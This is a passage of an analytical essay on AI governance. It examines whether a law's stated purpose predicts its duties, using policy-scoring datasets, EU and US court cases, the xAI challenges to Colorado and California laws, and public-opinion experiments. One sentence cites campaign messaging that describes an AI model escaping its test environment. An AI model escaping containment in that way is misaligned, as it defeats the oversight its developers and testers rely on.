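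## Tests across many laws at once

The comparisons so far rest on a couple of dozen texts that weren't chosen at random. People write about OMB's memoranda and the EU AI Act because something notable happened to them. If the same patterns are general, they should also appear in collections of hundreds of documents, where obscure bills count as much as famous laws. Researchers have built such collections and scored them in several ways, though mostly to answer other questions.

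### What AGORA contains

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs AGORA, the archive that supplied several of the texts discussed earlier. *Introducing AGORA* presents it as an improvement on older collections, most of which lacked detailed labels or a format that researchers could download and analyze. A test version launched in July 2024 with several hundred documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, AGORA's labels cover risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and fields of application.

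AGORA covers documents that deal directly with AI and usually leaves out general laws that also apply to it. A state that protects job applicants from biased software through ordinary discrimination law can therefore appear in AGORA to have no protection. This matters for rewritten AI laws like Colorado's, which left discrimination largely to existing law.

Most of the documents in AGORA are American, most of those are federal, and many are bills that never passed. A base rate calculated from AGORA therefore mainly reflects what members of Congress and federal agencies propose.

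### What the MIT scores measure

A language model produced the MIT scores for risk coverage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly with no specific measures, and 3 means it gives explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph.

A law can score high without imposing a strong duty. A bill that spends a page telling a federal agency to study deepfakes, with deadlines and a list of people to consult, could score 3 for false information without requiring anything of any company. A law with the single sentence "an employer must let a rejected applicant appeal to a human" might score only 2 for discrimination, although it gives the applicant far more protection.

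Even by this generous measure, most documents do little about the risks they mention. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* applies the scores to 684 federal documents. For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it reach a score of 3.

The forum post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* uses a stricter scale and finds weaker coverage. It scores 21 laws and other instruments from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for substantive provisions backed by enforcement. When the scores are grouped into eight areas of risk, 58 percent of the instrument-area pairs get a 0, 30 percent get only a mention, 10 percent get substantive provisions, and 2 percent get substantive provisions with enforcement. So about 70 percent of the time that an instrument raised an area of risk, it did no more than mention it. The sample is small and the scoring involves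 judgment, but the gap between mentions and substantive provisions is large enough that a study of reasons and duties can't treat a mention as a duty.

The accuracy of the MIT scores is also uncertain. Before scoring the whole collection, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents are too few to tell us much about the model's accuracy on 24 types of risk, many of which will hardly appear in any of them. A systematic validation study is still under way.

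The early results listed "governance failure", the risk that oversight itself breaks down, among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later warned that the model hadn't interpreted the category accurately enough for that result to be reliable. The scoring instructions said that describing an oversight body doesn't count unless the text also explains how oversight might fail, but the model probably counted such descriptions anyway. If so, it counted safeguards as concerns, which is an especially serious error in a test of whether concerns predict safeguards.

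### Scores for 91 policies

Carvão and colleagues sorted 91 policies into five groups by main aim: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. They then wrote 31 criteria, such as "bias and fairness" or "incident reporting", and weighted each one within its aim.

To score a policy, a program cuts it into overlapping passages of 200 words. An embedding model turns each passage and each criterion into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each criterion, the program keeps the score of the closest passage. The policy's score for an aim is the weighted average of its criterion scores. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, scored 67.45 on civil and human rights. Two of the six criteria behind that score were consumer protection (72.53) and bias (72.37), which have weights of 20 percent each.

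The table classes the EU AI Act under safety and security and Colorado's act under civil and human rights. In both cases, the team's grouping matches the category with the highest score. The other rows below are a check on how much can be concluded from the numbers.

| Document | Group chosen by the team | Civil and human rights | Safety and security | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety and security | 55.61 | 58.08 | 47.41 |
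| Colorado's 2024 act | Civil and human rights | 67.45 | 60.69 | 53.83 |
| California's SB 53, first entry | Safety and security | 52.08 | 55.28 | 48.37 |
| California's SB 53, second entry | Industrial policy | 47.89 | 43.87 | 44.86 |
| Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws | Safety and security | 53.53 | 49.26 | 50.58 |
| Sherman Act (1890) | Antitrust | 38.80 | 36.51 | 41.15 |

The Sherman Act, a US antitrust law that predates computers, scores 36.51 on AI safety. Across all policies and aims, scores range from 29.16 to Colorado's 67.45, so a score in the thirties is effectively close to zero.

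Scores are unreliable for comparing one law with another, and only the ranking of aims within a single law is very informative. Colorado's act scores 60.69 on safety, higher than 19 of the 20 policies in the safety group, including the EU AI Act. This is weak evidence that it is a safety law relabelled as a rights law, because it also outscores eight of the ten antitrust policies on antitrust, including the Sherman Act and the EU's Digital Markets Act, although it has nothing to do with monopolies. The act scores high on everything, perhaps because the criteria describe AI policy and nearly every sentence of the act is about AI.

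Even that ranking is unreliable when the scores are close. The EU AI Act scores less than 2.5 points higher on safety than on rights. Three laws appear twice in the table, in different groups and with different scores. SB 53's two safety scores differ by more than 11 points, possibly because the team scored different parts of the law, which also plans a public computing cluster. A Utah law's two rights scores differ by five points. The paper elsewhere gives the EU AI Act a safety score of 61.41, but the weighted criteria add up to 58.08, the figure in the table.

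Trump's order gets its highest score for civil and human rights, probably because it discusses the state protections it was meant to remove. A high score for emphasis therefore doesn't show that a law imposes a duty to protect those rights, or even aims to protect them.

### How the team checked its scores

Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 specialists, mostly Americans whom they or other interviewees knew. The specialists reviewed the aims and criteria but found the weights too abstract to criticize as numbers. The team also checked whether each policy scored highest in the group chosen for it beforehand. The paper's text reports a match for 73 of the 91 policies, but the scores in its table show only 69. All the antitrust policies matched, but only nine of the 20 safety and security policies did. Seven of the other eleven were recommendations from the White House's AI Action Plan, and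 all seven scored highest on national security.

This check is partly circular, because the team had used the same 91 policies to develop the criteria. The 883 AGORA documents provided a more independent check. The scoring program and two commercial language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, put similar numbers of documents into the antitrust, rights and industrial policy groups, but they separated safety from national security differently. Similar totals can also hide differences in how individual documents were classified. The researchers spot-checked the results against AGORA's own labels, which is less thorough than having people code a full sample.

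Carvão and colleagues also asked six commercial models to score five of the policies. All six ranked rights first for Colorado's act and safety first for SB 53, so the main label for each of these two laws is fairly secure. The models gave far lower scores to the other aims, which Carvão and colleagues describe as flattening a policy's complexity. The flatter scoring looks better in at least one case, where all six models gave Colorado's act a zero for antitrust.

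### Recitals and articles against three theories of ethics

Carvão and colleagues scored each law as a whole. Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, separated the Act's reasons (its recitals) from its requirements (its articles) and compared both with three theories of ethics. Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges an action by whether it respects rules and rights, consequentialism by its results, and virtue ethics by the character of the person acting.

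The researchers took an encyclopedia entry on each theory and removed names, references and discussion of rival theories. They used eight sentence encoders, which are small embedding models, to turn every sentence into numbers. For each encoder, they averaged the sentences of each text and scored how closely the averages pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. They ranked the theories separately for each encoder because the encoders' scores fall in very different ranges.

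With all eight encoders, duty-based ethics was the closest theory to both the recitals and the articles. In one typical encoder, it scored 0.440 for the recitals and 0.432 for the articles, while consequentialism scored 0.361 and 0.323. Consequentialism came second overall, but it fell behind virtue ethics in up to half of the comparisons that used sentences or short blocks instead of whole texts. The recitals were closer than the articles to every theory with every encoder.

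The last result may reflect a difference in style between the Act's recitals and its articles. Recitals are explanatory prose about dignity, trust and harm, like an encyclopedia entry on ethics. Articles consist largely of definitions, procedures and cross-references, and would probably be further from any essay. The result could also be evidence that the Act's moral purpose is weaker in its duties than in its reasons, and Albayrakoglu and Aydin think it fits the common reading of the Act as rights-based aims pursued through risk management.

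Albayrakoglu and Aydin point out that duty-based ethics may rank first simply because laws are full of rules, and so are descriptions of an ethics based on rules. Their figures support this explanation, because with every encoder the drop in similarity from recitals to articles is smallest for duty-based ethics. One would expect this if the articles' rule-like wording made up for their lack of moral vocabulary. A law unrelated to AI, such as a customs code, might get the same ranking. The researchers had no comparison set of other laws, and recommend that future work use one.

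Even with a comparison set, text similarity can't reliably tell a duty from an exemption, and neither can the policy scores. Text similarity also can't show who owes a duty or who can enforce it. It can't show that a reason produced a duty either, since lawmakers may have written both from a shared template. Albayrakoglu and Aydin therefore claim only an association.

### A proper test, with invented numbers

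Once researchers have coded reasons and duties separately, the test is simple. In an example with invented numbers, researchers collect 40 laws, 20 justified mainly by rights and 20 mainly by safety.

| Duty (invented figures) | Rights-led laws with the duty | Safety-led laws with the duty | Correct guesses without the justification | Correct guesses with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 27 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
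| Right to appeal | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 25 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

For impact assessments, the best guess is "yes" for both groups, so the justification adds nothing.

Rights to appeal appear in only 15 laws, so the best blind guess is "no", which is right 25 times. Someone who knows the justification should guess "yes" for the rights-led laws and "no" for the others. That gives 12 correct guesses in one group and 17 in the other, or 29 in total. Statisticians express the gain as a share of the original errors, a measure called lambda:

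lambda = (15 − 11) / 15 ≈ 0.27

Knowing a law's justification removes about a quarter of the mistakes in predicting whether it grants appeal rights. If justifications and appeal rights were unrelated, a gap as wide as 12 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time.

Counting correct guesses can miss a real difference, so the percentages matter too. If nine rights-led laws and three safety-led laws required human review, the duty would be three times as common among the rights-led laws. But most laws in each group would still lack the duty, so the best guess would be "no" for both groups and lambda would be zero.

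### What would spoil it

The gain of four correct guesses is fragile, and any of three ordinary problems could erase it.

Laws give several reasons, so coders will sometimes put a law in the wrong group. If they misplaced a quarter of the laws in each group at random, they would find about ten rights-led laws and five safety-led laws with a right to appeal. Using the justification to guess whether a law includes that right would then be correct 25 times, no better than guessing without it. A study might therefore find no link only because the laws were poorly labelled.

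Galton's problem, the double-counting of copied texts, causes the opposite error. Suppose that eight of the 12 rights-led laws with a right to appeal came from the same model bill. Counting those eight as one leaves 13 rights-led laws, five of them with the right. The best guess for both groups is then "no", so knowing a law's justification no longer improves the guess, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. Copying is common enough to take seriously. Carvão and colleagues describe how the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University traced shared wording across 1,804 state and federal proposals, including language reused from model bills. A researcher could use the same technique to group related texts before counting.

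Coders who see a law's title may also find the duties they expect. A clause saying that a company "shall consider requests for review" could count as a right to appeal or not, and a coder may say yes if the title mentions consumer protection. If three of the 12 recorded rights to appeal are clauses like this that were miscoded, the true figure is nine, and the best guess about whether a law includes the right is again "no". One team should therefore code the statements of purpose while another codes the duties from copies without titles, findings or recitals.

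Even a clear result could be due to confounding, so researchers would have to repeat the test on laws passed by the same party or under the same legal powers.

### Whether anyone has run it

No published study appears to have run this test on AI laws. Several have built parts of it.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has the coding closest to what this question requires. The team read 44 American and Chinese documents line by line, using an adapted version of AGORA's labels, and recorded risks and governance approaches separately. They were looking for subjects on which the two countries might cooperate, so they compared countries and didn't test whether a document's risks predicted its approach. The documents include company papers, and the team relied on discussion and sample checks without calculating how often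 coders agreed.

A personal project page, *Governance Genome Explorer*, comes closest to testing prediction. It sorts policies into six families using 347 features, and reports that a document's institutional form (who wrote it, how binding it is and whom it addresses) predicts its family far better than its content does. But the families came from clustering those same features, so the finding mostly reflects how the clusters formed and gives little support to the view that politics and legal powers matter more than reasons. The analysis also doesn't isolate the reasons a law gives or the individual duties it imposes.

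In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents, including SB 1047, and sorted nearly all of them into 23 types, such as incident reporting, third-party access, and user rights and recourse. Researchers can use these types to code the duties in AI laws. They also found that documents use the same term for different things. "Red teaming", for example, covers many methods of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and there is little agreement on who should do it. A coder who records only the term would treat different duties as the same.

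Their work also suggests that a test couldn't rely on a language model alone, at least of the kind available in 2025. When they tried using models to extract measures, the models sometimes invented, merged or left out items, so people did the extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting each measure's type, with a person checking each suggestion.

The archive already holds a suitable set of laws to start with. CSET has analyzed the governance strategies of 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and the risks and harms they address. Because all of them were enacted in one jurisdiction, neither failed bills nor constitutional differences would distort the test. However, few of Congress's AI laws give individuals an appeal, so a duty on which rights-led and safety-led laws should differ most may be too rare there to test. State laws would supply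 more examples, but they would also contain more copied text.

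## What a stated purpose does after a law is passed

Collections such as AGORA record duties as lawmakers wrote them, so two laws with identical duties would get identical codes. Judges could still interpret those duties differently later if the laws state different purposes. Suppose two legislatures both require "meaningful" human review when software helps to refuse someone a benefit, and neither defines the word. One law's stated purpose is fair treatment, and the other's is faster service. A judge applying the first law might insist that the reviewer read the applicant's own evidence, while a judge applying the second might accept a quick check for data-entry errors.

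### How judges use reasons to read unclear words

The EU's treaties oblige lawmakers to give reasons for every binding act, which is why regulations have recitals. The EU's Court of Justice reads a disputed article by its wording, context and aims, and it often looks for the aims in the recitals. In *Nilsson* (1998), the court set the main limit on this practice by ruling that recitals have no binding force and can't justify departing from an article. It later added that recitals can't support a reading clearly contrary to an article's wording.

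Recitals can still matter a great deal within that limit. The GDPR protects people against important decisions "based solely on automated processing". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The judges cited a recital that mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the applicant's protection.

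American agencies have gone the other way on a similar question. As worded, OMB's "principal basis" test covers more than decisions based "solely" on a machine, yet agencies have used it to exclude systems that inform a human's decision. The GDPR's concern for rights probably explains some of the contrast. But independent judges interpreted the GDPR, whereas agencies decide whether their own software is covered.

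In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, which lawyers had disputed for years because only a recital mentions one explicitly. The court based the right on an article about access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", mainly because people need an explanation to contest a decision.

Lawyers will find the AI Act harder to use in this way because its first article includes both market aims and the protection of rights, so a company and a rejected applicant can each quote it in their favor.

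American judges disagree about how much weight to give the reasons written into a statute. Jarrod Shobe, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes* (2019) that courts should treat findings as law because they pass both chambers and go to the president like the rest of the statute. Shobe thinks courts and scholars have neglected them.

One finding that did help decide a case narrowed the law's protection. In the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, Congress found that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. Two severely short-sighted applicants for pilot jobs later claimed protection under the act. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress could not have meant to cover everyone whose condition glasses or medicine corrects, because that would include far more than 43 million people. Congress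 rejected that reading in 2008 and deleted the number. In *Sturgeon v. Frost* (2019), the Court said that a statement of purpose can't override a statute's operative language.

California's SB 53 has findings and Illinois's SB 315 has none, but I doubt this will lead judges to read the duties the two laws share very differently. Both laws define catastrophic risk in the operative text, which leaves judges fewer unclear words to interpret.

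### The power to pass the law

A purpose matters more when lawmakers' authority depends on it. A measure based on Article 114 of the EU treaty must genuinely aim to improve the internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, partly because a ban on advertising on ashtrays and parasols did nothing to help trade. But the court also said that lawmakers may treat public health as a decisive factor if a measure does serve the market. EU lawmakers later passed a narrower ban, which the court upheld in 2006.

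To use Article 114, the AI Act's drafters had to show that different national AI rules would obstruct trade. They could then pursue rights within a common set of rules, but meeting that requirement does not guarantee that the rules respect rights. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice accepted the internal market as the basis for a directive that made telecom companies store records of their customers' communications. In 2014 it invalidated the same directive for violating the rights to privacy and data protection.

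Article 114 can also limit protection, because a law that opens a market restricts the rules national governments may add. Suppose one country required an outside auditor to check every credit-scoring system for bias. The AI Act lets providers assess these systems themselves, so a company could argue that the country was blocking a product that EU law allows. The Act makes an exception for national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, so a similar rule on workplace software would be more likely to survive a challenge. Someone who read only the Act's language about rights would probably not expect this limit.

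The statutes under which American regulators write rules constrain them in a similar way. From January 1, 2027, California and Colorado will both require notice of some automated decisions and, in many cases, review by someone with authority to overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains how differently the two sets of rules apply.

California's regulations come under its privacy law, so they cover only businesses above that law's thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. They also apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's rules are part of a consumer protection statute, have no size threshold and include nonprofits. A small charity that scores applicants for its apartments could be covered in Colorado and exempt in California. California often requires businesses that don't provide a human appeal to offer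 an opt-out, a familiar tool of privacy law.

### xAI against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The suit makes six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the law's justification as well as the duties it imposes, calling the law "decidedly not an anti-discrimination law".

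Their main evidence is an exception in the definition of algorithmic discrimination for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". They argue that developers would have to separate the discrimination Colorado opposes from the kind it favors and change their models' output to match, which would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. They also argue that the law applies to business conducted entirely in other states whenever it affects a Colorado resident, and that its key terms are too vague.

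For its equal protection claim, xAI adds that the law "lacks any legislative findings" about algorithmic discrimination. This is a serious objection in American law. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a city program that reserved construction work for minority-owned firms. The city had declared the program remedial but had too little evidence of past discrimination in its own construction industry. Colorado could have replied that permitting a company to widen opportunities is different from imposing a quota, but it would have had no enacted findings to support that reply.

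The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, alleging that Colorado's law violates equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and followed President Trump's December 2025 order to challenge such laws.

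No judge considered these arguments before the law changed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that all three parties asked to suspend the deadlines, and that a magistrate judge barred Colorado from penalizing violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement law passed in the same session, and legislators passed one in May.

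According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), xAI signaled that it would also seek an injunction against the new law. No court appears to have ruled on the constitutional claims since, and the 2024 law never took effect.

Davis Wright Tremaine lists the lawsuit and industry pushback among the reasons for the rewrite. If the lawsuit did contribute, the fairness justification made the safeguards easier to attack and helped weaken them without a court decision. This effect is hard to separate from local politics, because Governor Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the law. xAI's lawyers quoted his reservations, and the attorney general's remark that the law was "really problematic", in arguing against it.

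### Why a safety disclosure may fare better

Laws that only require companies to publish information also raise free-speech questions in the United States, because the state is dictating what a speaker must say. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review. Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates content, and laws rarely survive it. For commercial speech, courts use either an intermediate test or a lenient one named after the *Zauderer* case. The lenient test covers factual disclosures on "uncontroversial" subjects, if the disclosures are reasonably connected to an important public interest.

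The subject of a disclosure can therefore decide which test applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold's examples show that safety does not always win:

| What businesses had to disclose | Result |
|---|---|
| Information about their services, from crisis pregnancy centers | Struck down in 2018, because abortion is controversial |
| A warning that carrying a phone in a pocket may exceed radiation guidelines | Upheld in 2019 under the lenient test |
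| Cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate | Struck down, because scientists disagreed about the risk |
| Reports on how social media companies moderate subjects such as hate speech and racism | Blocked in 2024 under strict scrutiny |
| Reports on how online products could harm children | Blocked under strict scrutiny |

A duty to disclose "risks of algorithmic discrimination" resembles the moderation reports because the developer has to apply a politically disputed definition of unfairness. A duty to describe how a company tests whether its model can help make a weapon is more like a duty to report an existing practice. The judges in the 2024 case suggested that a state could require companies to disclose existing policies. The law firm Akerman similarly says that Illinois's SB 315 makes developers publish safety frameworks and leaves the public to judge them, whereas Colorado's 2024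 law tried to tell developers what their models should say or do.

The difference may not hold up in court, though. California's SB 53 also requires developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, as the state defines it. A court could see those summaries as opinions about harm, like the reports on children. Renaming a bias report as a safety report would not help much either if companies still had to decide what counts as bias.

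In a California case, a judge looked for a law's purpose in the statute itself. AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued over that law too, citing a legislative staff analysis to argue that its real aim was to root out bias. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal rejected the argument because the language about bias came from a supporter's testimony and nothing in the law requires disclosures about bias. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law.

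If AB 2013 had included a finding about biased models, xAI would have had a much better argument for strict scrutiny. Bernal still warned that the company might eventually win, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit on appeal.

### What regulators may add, and who enforces

A law's stated harm limits regulators most directly when it appears in a binding article. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission add a use to the list of high-risk AI without a new law, but only if the use falls within one of eight areas already listed, such as education or employment. The use must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list.

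Companion chatbots for lonely teenagers could meet the second condition but fail the first, because companionship is not a listed area. Software that helped private schools coordinate their fees would fall within education, but it could fail the second condition because it mainly harms competition and family budgets. In either case the Commission would probably have to ask the Parliament and national governments to amend the Act.

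The inclusion of fundamental rights gives the Commission more room than an ordinary product-safety law would. It could add a biased system to the high-risk list even if the system injures nobody. However, it would have to compare harms as different as intrusive monitoring of students and a wrongly refused loan, and Gasiola and colleagues found that a method for calculating risk is missing.

Colorado's attorney general can clarify by rule when software "materially influences" a decision, and the October 2026 draft rules contain a presumption about this. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks the attorney general to narrow that presumption to the statutory standard. Because the 2026 law has almost no statement of purpose, both sides have to argue from its definitions. A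 finding in the law that people deserve to know when software is used to judge them would have helped justify a broad rule.

Crenshaw also objects to the attorney general's plan to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber wants a binding grace period because officials can change the plan. The plan may affect applicants in 2027 more than any purpose clause.

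In the United States, a law's stated purpose is a poor predictor of who enforces it. Colorado's attorney general enforces a law about individual decisions, and California's enforces SB 53, as the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes. In the EU the link is a little closer. The AI Act requires governments to have a data protection authority or a similarly independent body oversee high-risk police AI. But a bank's credit-scoring system normally goes to the financial regulator, whose staff know far more about solvency than about discrimination. The Act's stated concern for rights would matter in that case, because it makes discrimination part of the regulator's job.

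### How often a purpose decides a case

A skeptic could accept every example so far and still say that purpose clauses rarely decide cases. xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in images supports this view. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the court refused an injunction in September 2026 mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ban's purpose had little bearing on that decision. Even when judges mention a law's purpose, they may have reached the result from its wording and cited the purpose as support.

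I think the skeptic is right about recitals and findings that add nothing to clear duties. The objection is weaker when the law makes the reason a condition, as Article 114 and Article 7 do, or when a constitutional test depends on what the state was trying to achieve. Court cases also show only part of the effect, because regulators write guidance and companies settle their compliance plans long before anyone sues, and a purpose may influence both without leaving a record.

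There is almost no record yet for AI laws. A Bulgarian court sent the Court of Justice questions about the AI Act in 2024, in a dispute over a phone company's automated billing, but the dispute arose before the relevant duties applied. The Act's main duties on high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. California and Colorado should provide evidence sooner, since their rules on human review start on the same day. If reviewers in the two states do different work for applicants in the same position, researchers will still have to establish whether the difference comes from the statutes' purposes, their wording or their enforcers.

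## What the evidence means for advocates

People who campaign for AI safeguards have to choose a bill's title, purpose clause and allies before courts settle how much a stated purpose matters. The three views of justifications lead to different priorities.

### Three strategies

If the justification for a law shapes the duties it imposes, advocates should push for the justification that supports the safeguard they want. This strategy works best for safeguards that few other justifications support, such as telling people that software helped to refuse them a benefit. OMB dropped that requirement when competitiveness became its main aim, while Colorado kept it in a law that sponsors still defended in terms of individual rights.

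The main risk is that the reason given for a law creates opponents who might have accepted the duty it imposes. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines AI laws that three US states passed between 2019 and 2022. Colorado legislators debated a 2021 bill on insurers' algorithms mainly as a question of discrimination and passed it on a party-line vote. A year later, some of the bill's vocal opponents supported limits on facial recognition, where racial bias was only one of several reasons given. The insurance bill still became law, so a divisive reason matters most when a sponsor needs votes from the other party.

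If the same duties recur under different labels, advocates should draft the duty carefully and let the sponsor choose the label. The impact assessment is the best example supporting this strategy, since governments have required it for privacy, fair procedure and competitiveness in turn. The main risk is that legislators rewrite the duty to fit its new label.

If politics decides both the reasons a law gives and the duties it imposes, advocates should build a coalition before arguing about either. Two of the groups that protested Newsom's veto of SB 1047 later sponsored SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed. The risk is that partners may demand concessions in return for their support, and SB 53 passed without the audits and shutdown duty in SB 1047.

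### The coalition's letter to OMB

After President Trump ordered OMB to revise its 2024 rules on federal agencies' use of AI, thirteen groups, including the ACLU (2025), wrote to OMB director Russell Vought in March 2025. They asked OMB to keep the public inventories of AI systems, the related notices to individuals, and the minimum practices for risky systems, and they defended these duties in the administration's own terms.

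The groups included digital rights organizations, the National Urban League and a Catholic lobby. They wrote that AI that harms rights and safety "is not effective AI" and risks wasting taxpayers' money. They quoted orders and guidance from Trump's first term, and began their list of sensitive uses with AI that blocks or hides protected speech, a subject many conservatives care about. They also made the traditional rights argument that due process requires the government to give people notice and a chance to object before taking something from them.

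| What the coalition asked OMB to keep | Main ground it gave | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public inventories of AI uses | A 2022 statute and Trump's 2020 order | Kept |
| Notice to people whom an AI-assisted decision harms | Due process and OMB's 2020 guidance | Dropped outside pilots |
| Impact assessments | Congress and the first Trump administration had both endorsed managing risk | Kept |
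| A rule against using AI whose benefits don't meaningfully outweigh its risks | Trump's 2020 order | Dropped as an explicit rule |
| Realistic testing and independent review | Some harms appear only in real use | Kept in weaker form |
| Checks for discriminatory effects | A 2020 statute | Narrowed to unlawful discrimination |
| Human review, public feedback and opt-out | Effective use of federal resources | Review and feedback kept, opt-out only in pilots |

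OMB kept most of the list, but this is poor evidence that the letter worked. Congress required the inventories, so OMB could not have abolished them. Trump's January order gave OMB 60 days to finish the revision, and the coalition wrote 42 days in. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told IAPP that the overlap between the two sets of rules showed a growing consensus about best practices. That consensus would have existed without the letter.

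The losses are also evidence against the letter's influence. In his 2020 order, Trump told agencies to look for uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". The coalition quoted that line, but OMB still dropped its explicit rule on the subject. To show that the letter changed anything, a researcher would need a draft from before March 6 or an account from an official who worked on the revision.

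The coalition's approach may still have been sensible. It required little, and it gave officials a way to keep existing practices while announcing a new policy. White House staff did something similar when they described the result as a fundamental shift from the previous administration.

### What survey experiments find

The largest experiment on this question, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026), surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would be national or international.

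Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. They preferred safety in every country, though in China the preference was not statistically significant. The preference did not differ between people on the left and the right.

None of the proposals specified any duties. Respondents knew why a rule would exist and who would write it, but not whether it would require an audit or a warning label. Some may have taken "safety" to mean stricter rules, in which case they were judging the content they expected as well as the reason.

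Advocates also disagree about whether warnings of human extinction distract from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or benefits, or saw no headlines.

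The catastrophe headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which participants thought AI was more likely to cause than existential harm. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

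Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the claim that readers who worry more about one risk must worry less about others. They don't settle whether catastrophic risk displaces other subjects in a legislature, where committees have limited time and sponsors must choose which bills to push.

A message can raise concern without being the best way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four, drawn from a list of 18. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters. The study measured the messages' relative appeal, so the ranking can't show how many people would sign a petition, let alone support a particular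 law.

Some campaigners combine the themes. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an incident in which a model escaped its test environment, and ending with catastrophe. It reports that this order appealed to both conservative and liberal focus groups, but the groups had no comparison message, so they can't show that the order caused the reaction.

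Security language seems less useful than campaigners might expect. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found less support for national-security testing than for mandatory safety testing before release. Support was 65 versus 72 percent among Republicans and 56 versus 72 percent among Democrats. The two questions described different policies, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

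None of these researchers kept one duty fixed and varied only the reason for it. In an experiment closer to an advocate's problem, researchers would describe the same annual audit to everyone, but tell one group that it prevents discrimination, another that it prevents bioweapons and a third that it helps American companies compete. Any difference in support would then come from the stated reason alone.

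Legislators might also respond differently from the public. The best experiment on them dates from late 2021, when Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send randomly varied emails to about 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Emails built around a story raised engagement by 30 percent compared with emails giving basic information about the think tank. Stories about economic competition and stories about ethical harm worked equally well with both parties. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which commits a legislator to very little.

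### Public support and enacted law

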